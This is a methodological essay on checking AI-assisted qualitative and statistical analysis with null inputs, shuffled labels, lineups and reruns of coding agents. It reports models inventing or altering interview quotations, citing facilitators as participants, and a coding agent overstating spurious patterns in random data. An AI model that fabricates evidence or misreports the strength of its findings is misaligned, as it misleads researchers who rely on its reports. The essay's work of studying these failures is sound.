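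Newer models have largely overcome this. Posit (2026) reports that the best score on the altered famous datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Almost all of Fable 5's remaining failures occurred when a safety filter passed the task to an older model. Some of the improvement may come from training on bluffbench itself, since it is public. Posit sells an AI assistant for data analysis, but these results do not obviously favour that product.

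In July, Posit (2026) released a harder version, bluffbench2, which hides realistic faults, such as a stuck sensor or missing values filled in by linear interpolation, in ordinary-looking analysis sessions. The best models scored 16%. They seem to have failed mainly because they didn't notice the faults, since models reliably mentioned the same kinds of fault when they were slightly more visible. Some models also added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the fault. An agent that has stopped reporting what it expects to see can therefore still miss faults in the data.

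### When an empty file gives false reassurance

A model may correctly report that a file is empty and still invent patterns in a full one. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in their chat products than through the programming interfaces that developers use. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt made the models in the chat products invent descriptions again. Passing an empty-input test may therefore show only that the product detects missing attachments. That ability does not help with a file of 1,000 rows of patternless answers, where nothing is missing. In Frailey's tests, Claude similarly recognised copied responses but reported differences between randomly labelled groups.

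A model that fails a null-input test can still use real data. GPT-5.1 answered many microscopy questions without the images, but its score rose by more than 17 percentage points when it was given them.

A null input is most informative when it looks like the real file. For survey comments, the analyst can use the same number of answers, of similar length, to an unrelated question. For interviews, full transcripts on another subject are better than an empty folder. The prompt should be identical to the one in the real analysis, including any sentence that allows the model to report that it found nothing.

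## Controls for themes drawn from interviews

If a model reports differences between two copies of the same file, the analyst knows it is wrong. Themes are harder to check because a set of interviews has no single correct list of them. Twenty interviews with nurses about night shifts could yield five broad themes or fifteen narrow ones, and both lists could be faithful to what the nurses said. There is also no obvious number to calculate on both the real and the shuffled data, as there is for a difference between two percentages.

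Human analysts are the usual benchmark, but they group material into themes differently from models. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) reports that a model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), Markelius, Dogan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a researcher separately analyse interviews with 31 disabled students who had talked to a robot and a voice assistant. One student said that the agent listened well, and that it would be great if it could help write an essay. The researcher coded this as a sense of being listened to, while Claude coded it as the robot being useful for practical tasks like emailing. The paper rates Claude's code as a poor reflection of what the student meant. The student never mentioned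 email, but each code covers about half of the remark.

Markelius and colleagues ran a permutation test on how well Claude's grouping of the passages matched the researcher's. The match scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. When they shuffled Claude's labels 100,000 times, the scores centred on zero, so the real overlap was well above chance. But the null hypothesis is that the two groupings are unrelated, and a model could score above chance by sorting passages according to a few topic words. The test does not show whether the interviews support either list of themes.

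Ratings of plausibility are weaker still. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding*, 13 of a model's 20 themes fully matched human ones and 7 matched in part, yet all 20 were rated "very reasonable". A theme guessed from the research question alone would probably have been rated the same. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025) compares GPT-4o's themes with human themes in data from a charity and reports a similarity in meaning of 0.76 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. Any two descriptions of one charity's work will have a lot in common, so it is hard to tell whether that is high unless themes written without the data are scored the same way.

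### Invented and altered quotations

A quotation, unlike a theme, can be checked word for word against the transcript. *What happens when you run the same AI qualitative research synthesis prompt* describes the first of several workshops in 2025, in which researchers ran one prompt on one dataset 30 times with GPT-4o. The runs produced between 5 and 18 themes each, with a median of 10.5. The themes matched human ones fairly well, but every participant found quotations that the model had altered or invented.

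The workshops eventually covered 129 runs and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that runs on a local computer. According to *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times*, all four models invented quotations and attributed others to the wrong person. Participants felt that checking the output properly took more work than doing the analysis themselves. These findings come from someone who sells training in evaluating such tools. They also don't establish how common the errors were, since "every participant found an error" could describe an error rate of 2% or 50%.

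Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, measured how often Microsoft Copilot invented quotations. In September 2024 they gave it the interviews and documents behind five published health studies. They used a single prompt to request four to eight themes, with supporting quotations and the number of participants behind each theme, in at most 800 words. They then searched the data for every quotation. On average, 57.5% of the quotations in each study were invented. All 14 quotations were correct in one study, but 33 of 44 were invented in the other four.

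The same researchers could not find 15% of the human teams' published quotations either. Many of those quotations probably come from unreleased interviews, because one team had released only 15 of its 54.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) blames the procedure for Copilot's failure. De Paoli reanalysed one of the five datasets, which contains interviews with parents who have traits of borderline personality disorder and with professionals who support such parents. GPT-4o coded one interview at a time, and further prompts merged the codes and built themes. Copilot had invented seven of its eight quotations from this dataset. De Paoli traced all 21 of the GPT-4o quotations he sampled to the interviews, although the model had shortened four. With a sample that small, the true rate of invention could still be as high as 16%. The model and the procedure both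 changed, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered, but splitting up the work takes little extra effort and probably helps.

Newer models invent fewer passages. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) checked every passage that three systems cited from a two-hour focus group about an AI tool for people with chronic conditions. One of the systems, QualiGPT, runs ChatGPT with ready-made prompts for thematic analysis.

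| Study | System | Quotations checked | Invented or unsupported | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowsey and colleagues | Copilot, whole dataset at once | 58 | 33 | 3 altered |
| De Paoli | GPT-4o, one interview at a time | 21 | 0 | 4 shortened |
| Hill and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 34 | 0 | 2 partial matches, 1 from a facilitator |
| Hill and colleagues | QualiGPT | 55 | 2 | 3 partial matches, 5 from facilitators |
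| Hill and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 79 | 0 | 8 from facilitators |

The most interesting errors in the table are the 14 times the systems cited facilitators as evidence of what participants thought, even though the transcript clearly marked who was speaking and the systems had been told not to code the researchers. The facilitators had opened the session by presenting the proposed tool, so a theme that rests on their words may only repeat the researchers' own idea. Searching the transcript for the exact words would not catch any of these errors, because the quotations are real.

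A model can disagree with human coders about which passages to cite without inventing any. Wen and colleagues report a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.53 for extracting excerpts. If human selections were the standard, as seems likely, people had also chosen 41% of the model's excerpts, and the model found 53% of the excerpts people chose. The other 59% of the model's excerpts may include genuine passages that the human coders passed over.

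### Stable themes can still be false

Researchers sometimes rely on agreement between runs instead of checking the themes. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues (2025) ran three models six times each on an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Average kappa between runs was 0.84 to 0.91, which they present as validation. They kept the themes that appeared in at least half of a model's runs.

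One of these themes was the integration of art therapy and psychedelic therapy, which was the subject of the interview. A model could produce this theme in every run from its prior expectations, without reading the transcript, and agreement between runs would be just as high.

Low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement. If a theme appears in only 3 of 30 runs, the analyst should not build a report on it without going back to the interviews. To interpret high agreement, the analyst needs a baseline, which can come from running the prompt six times on unrelated transcripts and calculating agreement in the same way. If those runs agree just as well, the agreement on the real interviews is no evidence that the themes came from those interviews.

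### Matching every quotation to its transcript

The first control needs little more than a text search:

1. Ask for word-for-word quotations, each with its interview number and speaker. The researchers behind *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* changed their prompt in this way after a trial run, because paraphrases were hard to check.
2. Search the transcripts for each quotation with an ordinary program, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.
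3. If a quotation is missing, search for pieces of it. Jowsey and colleagues tried any three consecutive words, then keywords. This separates altered quotations from invented ones.
4. Check who was speaking, and count how many interviewees stand behind each theme.
5. Read the passage around each quotation and decide whether it supports the theme.

Quotations need to be searched for in the transcripts even when the model gives a precise reference. *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* reports that a model invented quotations and supplied page and line numbers for them. The search program also needs a test. The analyst can add ten genuine quotations and ten invented ones to its input and check whether it sorts them correctly.

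The analyst has to judge whether a shortened quotation is acceptable. In one of De Paoli's examples, a professional complained that there was never any childcare, mentioned school holidays, abandoned another sentence partway through, and then said "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the first and last parts into one continuous quotation. De Paoli considers this normal tightening, but readers take quotation marks literally, so the analyst should restore the missing words or mark the cut.

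Checking where the quotations come from is also useful. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some of the datasets ran to more than 150 pages. If quotations were spread evenly through a 150-page file, about 2% would come from the first three pages.

Even a model with a perfect score on all five steps may have cited genuine support and left out the contrary cases, as in Liu and colleagues' test. If a report says that most nurses feel isolated, someone has to read every interview and count the nurses who said so and those who said the opposite.

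### Mixing in interviews from another study

Childs replaced all the interviews with ones from a different study and got themes that matched the prompt. A subtler test would replace only some of the interviews. No one seems to have published such a test on themes written by a model, so what follows is a proposal.

Suppose the analyst takes 15 of the nurse interviews and adds 5 of similar length and layout from a study of location-sharing apps. Before the model runs, someone reads the 5 added interviews and notes which of the expected themes they could support, since an app user may well complain of being tired. The analyst then shuffles the 20 files, gives them to the model with the usual prompt, and traces every quotation to its source.

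If the model attached quotations to themes without regard to content, about a quarter of the quotations would come from the app interviews. A sound analysis would use almost no quotations from those interviews for themes about night work, and would either give the app users their own theme or flag them as not belonging. The clearest failure would be a sentence such as "all 20 participants described the strain of night shifts".

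A result of zero is ambiguous, since a model that reads only the first few pages may never reach the extra interviews. Repeating the run with the files in a different order helps to show whether this happened. If the model reports that five files are about something else, that shows only that it can tell nurses from app users. The analyst can make the test harder by using interviews closer to the topic, such as interviews with call-centre staff who also work nights. These share much of the vocabulary, so a model that is filling in expected themes has fewer cues that the interviews are off topic.

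### Picking the real report out of a lineup

The third control comes from statistical graphics, where researchers had a similar problem. A person who looks at a scatterplot may notice a curve, a cluster or a gap, and can't list in advance everything that would count as a discovery. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) adapted the police lineup to this problem in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. The analyst generates 19 plots from null data, for instance by shuffling one variable against the other, and hides the real plot among them. A viewer who has not seen the data then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data are another draw from the null, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

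The viewer does not have to name the feature beforehand, and nobody has to turn it into a number. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) recommends the method for situations where no numerical test exists, which is the situation with themes. Again, there seems to be no published use on themes written by a model. It could work as follows for a claim that links different parts of people's accounts, such as that nurses who feel unsupported also plan to leave:

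1. Split the interviews by question. For each question, deal the answers out again at random among the nurses. Do this 19 times to make 19 null datasets.
2. Run the same prompt on the real dataset and on each null dataset, in separate sessions.
3. Remove the quotations and put the 20 reports in random order.
4. Ask a judge who knows neither the interviews nor the reports to pick the one that describes the clearest link between people's answers, and to write down the reason.

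A correct pick has a p-value of 0.05 even if the judge is bad at the task, because a judge who guesses will be right one time in twenty. A bad judge only lowers the test's power. Another language model could therefore be the judge, provided the study was not in its training data. It could also read more reports than a person would tolerate. Twenty reports of 800 words add up to 16,000 words, and p-values below 0.05 require more reports or more judges.

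Buja and colleagues use the binomial distribution to calculate a p-value when there are several judges. If three of five pick the real report, the p-value is about 0.001, assuming the judges choose independently. But if the real report stands out by chance, all five may pick it, and their picks are then little more evidence than one pick would be. Giving each judge new null reports reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because all the judges still see the same real report.

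The choice of null data matters more than any of this. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) warns that some nulls are obviously false, and that having to choose one adds a degree of freedom that an exact test doesn't have. In shuffled interviews, for example, a nurse may have three children in one answer and none in the next, and the model may remark on the contradictions. The judge would then find the real report easily, for a reason unrelated to support or plans to leave. This is less of a problem with open-ended survey answers than with long conversations, and the worst cases should be apparent from the judge's written reason.

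Shuffling also does not change the simplest themes. If most nurses say they are exhausted, that theme will be in all 20 datasets and should appear in all 20 reports. For a plain list of themes, the model can instead write the null reports without any transcripts. A correct pick then shows that the interviews changed the list, but not that they improved it.

The null reports are useful even without a judge. Buja and colleagues describe a second procedure, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which an analyst looks at null plots and someone counts the "discoveries". An analyst who finds the link between support and leaving in 12 of the 19 null reports should give it little weight in the real one. But a claim that is absent from all 19 null reports may still be a fluke, because each report will probably contain a few claims that appear nowhere else.

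### The objection from interpretive researchers

Many qualitative researchers would reject this approach. In reflexive thematic analysis, the analyst makes themes by interpreting the data from a particular position, and a different analyst would rightly make different ones. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the method, reject the idea that coding can be accurate (quoted in Glessmer, 2026). If a theme can't be inaccurate, it has no null hypothesis, and a p-value for it is meaningless. In the open letter *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers in 32 countries argue that such analysis requires a human researcher. On this view, better controls would not make a model acceptable.

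Others accept much of the concern but not the ban. Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) argues for using AI critically. De Paoli thinks it is an empirical question whether a person and a model together can produce something close enough to a human analysis.

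The objection is right about part of a thematic report. "The ward becomes a second family at night" is an interpretation, and neither a lineup nor a comparison with another analyst's list could refute it. But the same report may say that 14 of 20 nurses compared their colleagues to family, or quote one of them doing so. Those claims about what people said can be false, and qualitative researchers already treat them that way. Jowsey led both the open letter and the Copilot reanalysis, which counted an invented quotation as an error whether it came from Copilot or a human team.

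## Shuffling group labels on held-out documents

When texts come from two groups, an analyst can measure how often a model correctly guesses which group an unlabelled text came from, and compare that number with the result on shuffled data. A list of themes provides no obvious number to compare. Suppose some nurses work only nights and others rotate between days and nights. If the two groups describe their work differently, a model that has read labelled examples from both should guess the group of a new text more often than chance. If they describe it in the same way, the model will do no better than chance, even if it could write a page about their supposed differences.

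Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) built a significance test on this idea in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*. They designed it for randomised trials in which one group receives a treatment and both groups answer open questions, but it works for any two groups of texts.

### Guessing the group of unseen texts

The test has four steps:

1. Split the texts at random into a training half and a held-out half.
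2. Give the model the training texts with their group labels and the held-out texts without them, and ask it to guess the group of each held-out text.
3. Calculate the accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses.
4. Shuffle the true held-out labels many times, leave the guesses alone, and recalculate the accuracy after each shuffle.

If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real accuracy) / (1 + B)

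The split is necessary because a model can always find some difference between groups in texts whose labels it has seen, even if it is only that one night nurse mentions a dog. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting for this reason and describes it as simulating a fresh experiment.

An analyst who compared the groups on tone, length and dozens of topics would have to correct for all those comparisons. Here the model can use any feature of the text, and there is still only one number to test. However, a significant result shows only that the groups differ, not how.

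The test also takes little compute, because the model makes its guesses once and each shuffle only rescores them. Shuffling the labels before the whole analysis requires running the model again for every shuffle.

### An example with eight texts

Suppose there are eight held-out texts, four from each group, and the model guesses "A" for four of them and "B" for the other four. There are 70 ways to assign four A labels and four B labels to the texts. For each assignment, the number of correct guesses depends only on how many of the four texts guessed as A are labeled A. If three are, then three of the texts guessed as B are labeled B, so six guesses are correct. This happens in 4 × 4 = 16 of the 70 assignments.

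| Correct guesses | Assignments that give this result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1/70 = 0.014 |
| 6 | 16 | 17/70 = 0.24 |
| 4 | 36 | 53/70 = 0.76 |
| 2 | 16 | 69/70 = 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 70/70 = 1 |

Almost a quarter of random labellings would score at least six out of eight. With 80 held-out texts and the same 75% accuracy, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

### The added ones

The 70 assignments in the table already include the true labelling, so nothing needs to be added to the fraction. With 100 texts there are too many assignments to list, so a program draws a random sample, which will almost never include the true labelling. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the true labelling along with the sample.

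Many programs leave the real result out of the count when they compute the p-value, and Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this produces too many false positives. Suppose an analyst draws 20 shuffles and divides the number that match or beat the real result by 20. The p-value is 0.05 or lower when at most one shuffle does so. If there is no effect, the real result is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so it comes first or second 2/21 of the time. This gives a false positive rate of 9.5% instead of 5%.

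With 1,000 shuffles the error is negligible for a single test, but it can still produce false positives when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which differs between two groups. With 1,000 shuffles per gene, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, and they would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. An analyst who tested thousands of words or model-written themes this way would have the same problem. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal proofs and the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact.

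### Why the test is valid for any model

The model makes its guesses from the training texts, their labels and the unlabelled held-out texts, so the guesses are fixed before anyone compares them with the held-out labels. If group has nothing to do with what people write, every possible assignment of the held-out labels was equally likely to be the true one. A shuffle also picks each assignment with equal probability, so the true labelling's accuracy is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. It will be in the top 5% at most 5% of the time, and ties can only make the p-value larger.

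This argument holds however the model guesses. Suppose it assumes that older customers find apps confusing and guesses "older" for every confused comment. If older customers' comments are no more confused than anyone else's, those guesses will match the true labels only by chance. A prior expectation that would invalidate a written comparison therefore can't produce false positives here more often than the threshold allows, although a model that guesses badly will make real differences harder to detect.

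### Naming the differences and scoring them by hand

After the test finds a difference, Modarressi and colleagues have the model describe it. In a new session, the model reads the labelled training texts and proposes up to six themes, each with a scale, such as 0 to 3 for how much a text discusses finance. People then score the held-out texts on these scales without seeing the group labels, and the analyst compares the groups' average scores. This comparison is a fair test of the themes because they come only from the training half.

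Modarressi and colleagues insist on human scorers because a model may apply its own theme wrongly. In their example, a model proposes that one group of texts is about cars, then counts every text that mentions a vehicle, even a boat. Splitting the data does not correct scoring errors that differ by group. If one group mentions boats more often, the scores will differ on held-out texts too, and the p-value will be small even though the claim about cars is false.

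The researchers can drop, edit or add themes before they open the held-out half, and they may well need to. If the treatment was a job-training course, for example, the theme that best separates the groups may be that one of them mentions a course, which is true but doesn't show what the course achieved. A third party can keep the held-out half until the researchers commit to a list of themes, so that they can't choose themes to fit it. Modarressi and colleagues prefer this to fixing the whole procedure in advance, partly because a model may give different answers on two identical runs.

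The last step measures how much of the difference the themes capture. A simple statistical model guesses each text's group from its theme scores alone, and the analyst compares its accuracy with that of the language model, which read the full text:

completeness = (accuracy from theme scores − baseline) / (accuracy from full text − baseline)

The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. A completeness near 1 means the themes separate the groups about as well as the full texts do. A completeness near 0 means the groups differ in some way that the themes don't capture.

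### Results on economics abstracts

Modarressi and colleagues tried this on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers. One team member labeled each abstract by whether it matched their own research interests, so no model could have seen the labels in training. The team held out 100 abstracts, 29 of which were labeled "interesting", and another member scored the held-out abstracts.

| Basis for the guesses | Accuracy | Completeness |
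|---|---|---|
| Always the larger group | 71% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full text | 86% | 100% |
| Themes scored by a person | 85% | 93% |
| Themes scored by Gemini | 81% | 67% |
| Topic model, an older word-based method | 73% | 13% |

None of the 10,000 shuffles reached Gemini's 86%. The paper reports this as p = 0.000, but its own formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. That gives a p-value of 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, which doesn't change anything important.

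The completeness figures are imprecise because Gemini beat the baseline by only 15 abstracts, so each abstract accounts for almost 7 points of completeness. The gap between 93% and 100% is one abstract, and the gap between the person's scores and Gemini's is four.

The themes did best where the difference between the groups was large. On a scale from 0 to 3, the interesting abstracts averaged 1.45 for causal inference and the others 0.24. Microeconomics did worse. Gemini had concluded from the training half that the interesting papers often dealt with microeconomic settings such as labour markets. On the held-out half, the human scorer rated the interesting papers lower for microeconomics than the others (0.55 against 0.89), while Gemini rated them higher (0.55 against 0.38). The paper counts the difference in the human scores as significant, but its standard errors imply a p-value of about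 0.09. Whether or not the difference is significant, the human scores do not support Gemini's conclusion about microeconomics.

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. A newer model would probably guess and score better, but the test's validity does not depend on that. The abstracts did not come from a randomised trial, so the example demonstrates the method outside its intended use.

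Researchers have since used a similar prediction test in a real trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes an experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it. According to *Text Outcomes for RCTs*, a guide based on that study, a classifier could distinguish weaker from stronger owners by the changes they made to their businesses, but not by their questions to the adviser or the advice they got. This suggests that the two groups differed in which advice they followed.

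Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used newer models to automatically describe how a language model's answers differed from those of a modified version. For each topic, one model read 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference. Another model then scored how well held-out answers fitted the proposal, without being shown which version had produced each answer.

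Pope and colleagues also ran something close to both kinds of control. When they planted one of 36 personalities in the second version, at least one proposal in every run identified it, and on average 65% of the topics produced a proposal that did. When the second version had only been trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences in values and personality passed the test. The procedure costs about nine cents per proposal. But no person scored the answers, so a proposal could pass and still misdescribe the difference, for example by calling boats cars.

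### Shuffling words and shuffling whole texts

The proof assumes that the shuffled units are exchangeable. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) also assumes this for permutation tests on model outputs. Whether they are exchangeable depends on what the analyst treats as a unit, and corpus linguistics, the statistical study of large text collections, has a clear example of a unit that is too small.

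*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, the study of Irish parliamentary debates mentioned earlier, first compared word frequencies in 919 transcripts from 2001–2010 with those in 925 transcripts from 1991–2000. The usual test found significant differences for about 40% of the 193,170 distinct words at the 0.05 threshold, and for 29% at 0.01. Some of these differences must be real, since ministers and issues change over a decade. But the usual test also flagged far too many words when the study divided transcripts at random, with no systematic difference between the groups. A permutation test that shuffled whole transcripts mostly avoided this problem.

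As an extreme example, suppose one debate mentions someone called Simon 20 times and no other debate mentions a Simon. If the two collections are equally large and each mention is assigned to one of them independently, the chance that all 20 land in the same collection is about 1 in 500,000. "Simon" would therefore be a highly significant keyword of that decade under the usual test. But all 20 mentions are in one transcript, so they stay together however the analyst shuffles whole transcripts, and the p-value is 1.

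Real differences can still show up under the stricter test. In a comparison of two small sets of Reuters articles, one about company takeovers and one about crude oil, the p-value for "acquire" rose from 0.0003 to 0.005. *Keyword Analysis Using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) documents the free R package that produced these results.

### Several answers from one person

If each nurse answered five questions, all five of a nurse's answers should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model may recognise the writer of a held-out answer from one of her labelled answers, perhaps because she writes in capitals or mentions her twins, and copy the label. Its accuracy would then reflect its ability to recognise people, not a difference between the groups. Pope and colleagues kept all answers to the same prompt together for a similar reason.

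As in a placebo file, all of one person's answers must share a label after every shuffle. Suppose the eight held-out texts in the worked example came from only four people, two per group, who wrote two texts each. There are then 6 ways to assign the labels instead of 70, and a perfect score gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. Shuffling the texts separately would give 0.014, but it would treat four people as if they were eight. If a trial assigned whole hospital wards to the treatment, labels must be shuffled by ward, so 200 nurses on four wards still allow only 6 assignments.

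The simplest solution is to join all of a person's answers into one text. *Text Outcomes for RCTs* recommends this partly because someone who sends 60 messages would otherwise count 60 times as much as someone who sends one.

### Groups with a different mix of people

Suppose a trial has equal numbers of English and French speakers, and the researchers assign 80% of the English speakers and 20% of the French speakers to the treatment. A model that guesses "treated" for every English text and "control" for every French one will be right 80% of the time, even if the treatment did nothing. In a permutation test that shuffles all the labels together, this accuracy would appear highly significant, because the shuffling breaks the link between language and treatment that the researchers created.

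Shuffling the labels separately within each language solves this problem. Then 80% of the English texts are "treated" after every shuffle, so the accuracy of those guesses is always 80% and the p-value is 1. Modarressi and colleagues note that their results extend to trials with stratified assignment like this, and to trials that assign whole clusters. Mildenberger suggests shuffling within each type of text when a collection mixes newspaper articles and tweets.

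This works only for differences the analyst knows about and has recorded. In an ordinary survey, the groups may also differ in age, education or interviewer, and a significant result does not show which of these differences the model detected. Even in a randomised trial, the treatment may change who answers. *Text Outcomes for RCTs* therefore recommends checking first whether the treatment affected how many people wrote anything, and how much they wrote.

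### When the labels leak

A model can score well without finding any interesting difference if the text reveals the group. For example, a participant who writes "the course taught me a lot" reveals that they were in the treatment group. The test result is still valid, because the texts do differ, but the analyst learns only that people on a course mention it. Row order, dates and respondent numbers can also reveal the group, so Modarressi and colleagues randomised both the order and the document numbers.

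A more serious problem arises if the model has seen the held-out labels themselves. The training data may include a published dataset along with its group column. The model could then recall the labels, and the proof would no longer apply because the model's guesses would depend on them. Modarressi and colleagues avoided this by making up their own grouping of abstracts. Other analysts can use data that have never been public or that appeared after the model's training ended. An agent needs an additional precaution because it may be able to open the original file or search for it online.

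The researcher can also leak the labels, by rewriting the prompt after seeing a disappointing held-out accuracy and testing again on the same documents. The choice of prompt then depends on the held-out labels, so only new data can provide a fair test.

### Small samples and unlucky splits

With three held-out texts per group, a perfect score gives a p-value of exactly 0.05, and with fewer the test cannot reach significance. Splitting the texts makes this worse because half of them go to training.

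Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Suppose there are 40 held-out texts, 20 per group, and the model assigns 20 to each group. If 26 are correct, the p-value is 0.056. The next possible result is 28 correct, with a p-value of 0.013. A test at the 0.05 threshold therefore has an actual false positive rate of 1.3%, so it misses more real differences than a test with a 5% rate would.

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) ran simulations with 40 observations in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* and found that accuracy-based tests generally detected fewer real differences than tests that compared the groups' averages directly. Using earlier theoretical work, they calculate that, in large samples, a simple classifier with half the data held out needs at least 6.3 times as many observations as a direct test. That figure is for numerical data and may not apply to language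 models, which know a lot about language before they see any examples. Still, a non-significant result from a small survey is weak evidence that two groups write alike.

The measure is less coarse if the model gives a probability for each text instead of only A or B. *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) replaces the guesses with a model's calculation of how probable each text is when it follows other texts from one group or the other. The two halves of the data then swap roles so that every text contributes to the test, and the procedure averages the results over 25 random splits. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many current products do not provide.

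Averaging over splits helps because the result from any single split depends partly on chance. *Text Outcomes for RCTs* reports that with a few hundred people and 40% of them held out, accuracy typically varies by 4 to 5 percentage points between splits. In the Kenyan study, moving from one split to 100 weakened one of the main claims and showed that a result that had looked worse than chance was noise.

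A single split gives a valid p-value if the analyst chooses the split in advance, but not if the analyst tries several and reports the best one. The analyst also cannot calculate a valid p-value from the spread of accuracies across 100 splits, because the splits reuse the same texts. To test the average accuracy, the analyst has to shuffle the labels before splitting and repeat all 100 splits for each shuffle.

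## Rerunning an agent's whole analysis on shuffled data

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a randomly generated table of 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Kucharski then asked if this was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude counted about 25 tests, multiplied the p-value by 25 to get 0.475, and concluded that nothing in the dataset was significant.

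Kucharski opened a new session with the same file and asked again. This time Claude reported that women had 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8 (p = 0.0001). It also offered explanations, such as that women may count more activities as leisure.

The second finding would remain significant after the correction that removed the first, because 25 × 0.0001 is 0.0025. Claude would have had to run 500 tests for the corrected p-value to reach 0.05. The two sessions are also inconsistent. In the first, Claude claimed to have made all the group comparisons and called education its strongest result, although the same file apparently contained a much stronger one. Claude may have skipped the comparison between women and men, used a different test or made a mistake.

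An agent's count of its own tests is a poor basis for a multiple-testing correction. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, had GPT-6.1-Sol analyse a dataset on minimum wages and fast-food jobs 200 times, with the restaurants' states shuffled. The number of tests the model reported running ranged from 12 to 1,252, with a median of 30.

### Why the agent has to start over

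In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the data, has the agent start again with the same prompt, records what it finds, and repeats this many times. The results form a null distribution for the whole analysis, so no one has to count the comparisons the agent tried.

Running only the agent's final script on the shuffled data would reproduce the misleading p-value. Claude's final script tests only education against leisure, a pair that Claude picked because it stood out, and on shuffled data that correlation reaches p = 0.019 about 1.9% of the time. An agent that starts over looks at everything again and reports whatever stands out this time. If it runs 25 independent tests, the smallest p-value will be 0.019 or lower in 38% of files with no real pattern. Starting over can take much longer than rerunning the script. In some of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, the agent took up to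 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the chosen code took to run.

The test on held-out documents needs no such reruns, but an agent exploring a table sees the outcome while it decides what to test.

The agent also decides which outliers to drop, how to group people by age and how to word the result. Claude called the difference between women and men a "large, statistically robust gap". If readers will act on a phrase like that, the analyst should find out how often the agent writes something equally strong about shuffled files. To do this, the analyst needs to choose a measure in advance, such as the smallest p-value in the report or a score from a judge who does not know which file was real. The p-value is then calculated with the same formula as for shuffled group labels, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffled files.

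### Random variation between runs

Kucharski's two sessions gave different answers to the same question about the same file. Such randomness does not invalidate the comparison, provided that every run is fresh. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a run as

result = A(data, ξ)

where A is the model with its prompt, tools and settings, all held fixed, and ξ is everything random in the run, such as which words the model happens to choose. If the real dataset and each shuffled copy get their own independent draw of ξ, they remain exchangeable when there is no effect, and the argument for shuffled group labels still holds. Randomness in the agent makes real effects harder to detect, but it does not raise the false positive rate. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar argument to check whether two online services run the same model. It shuffles the service labels on their responses, which is valid only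 if the responses to different queries are independent.

A fresh run starts from the same files, with no memory of earlier runs and no access to their folders. Otherwise, an agent that has just analysed five patternless files might be less likely to report a pattern in the sixth. The real and shuffled files must also get the same number of runs. If an analyst runs the agent five times on the real file and keeps the most striking result, they must do the same with every shuffled file.

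Comparing one real run with one shuffled run reveals very little, because an agent's results can change between runs on the same data. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) tested a multi-agent system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, removing one agent at a time and rerunning the system on 624 patients. The removed agents worked only after the ranking was complete, so removing them could not affect it. Yet the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because the model produced a new ranking on each run.

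### Two checks for yes-or-no questions

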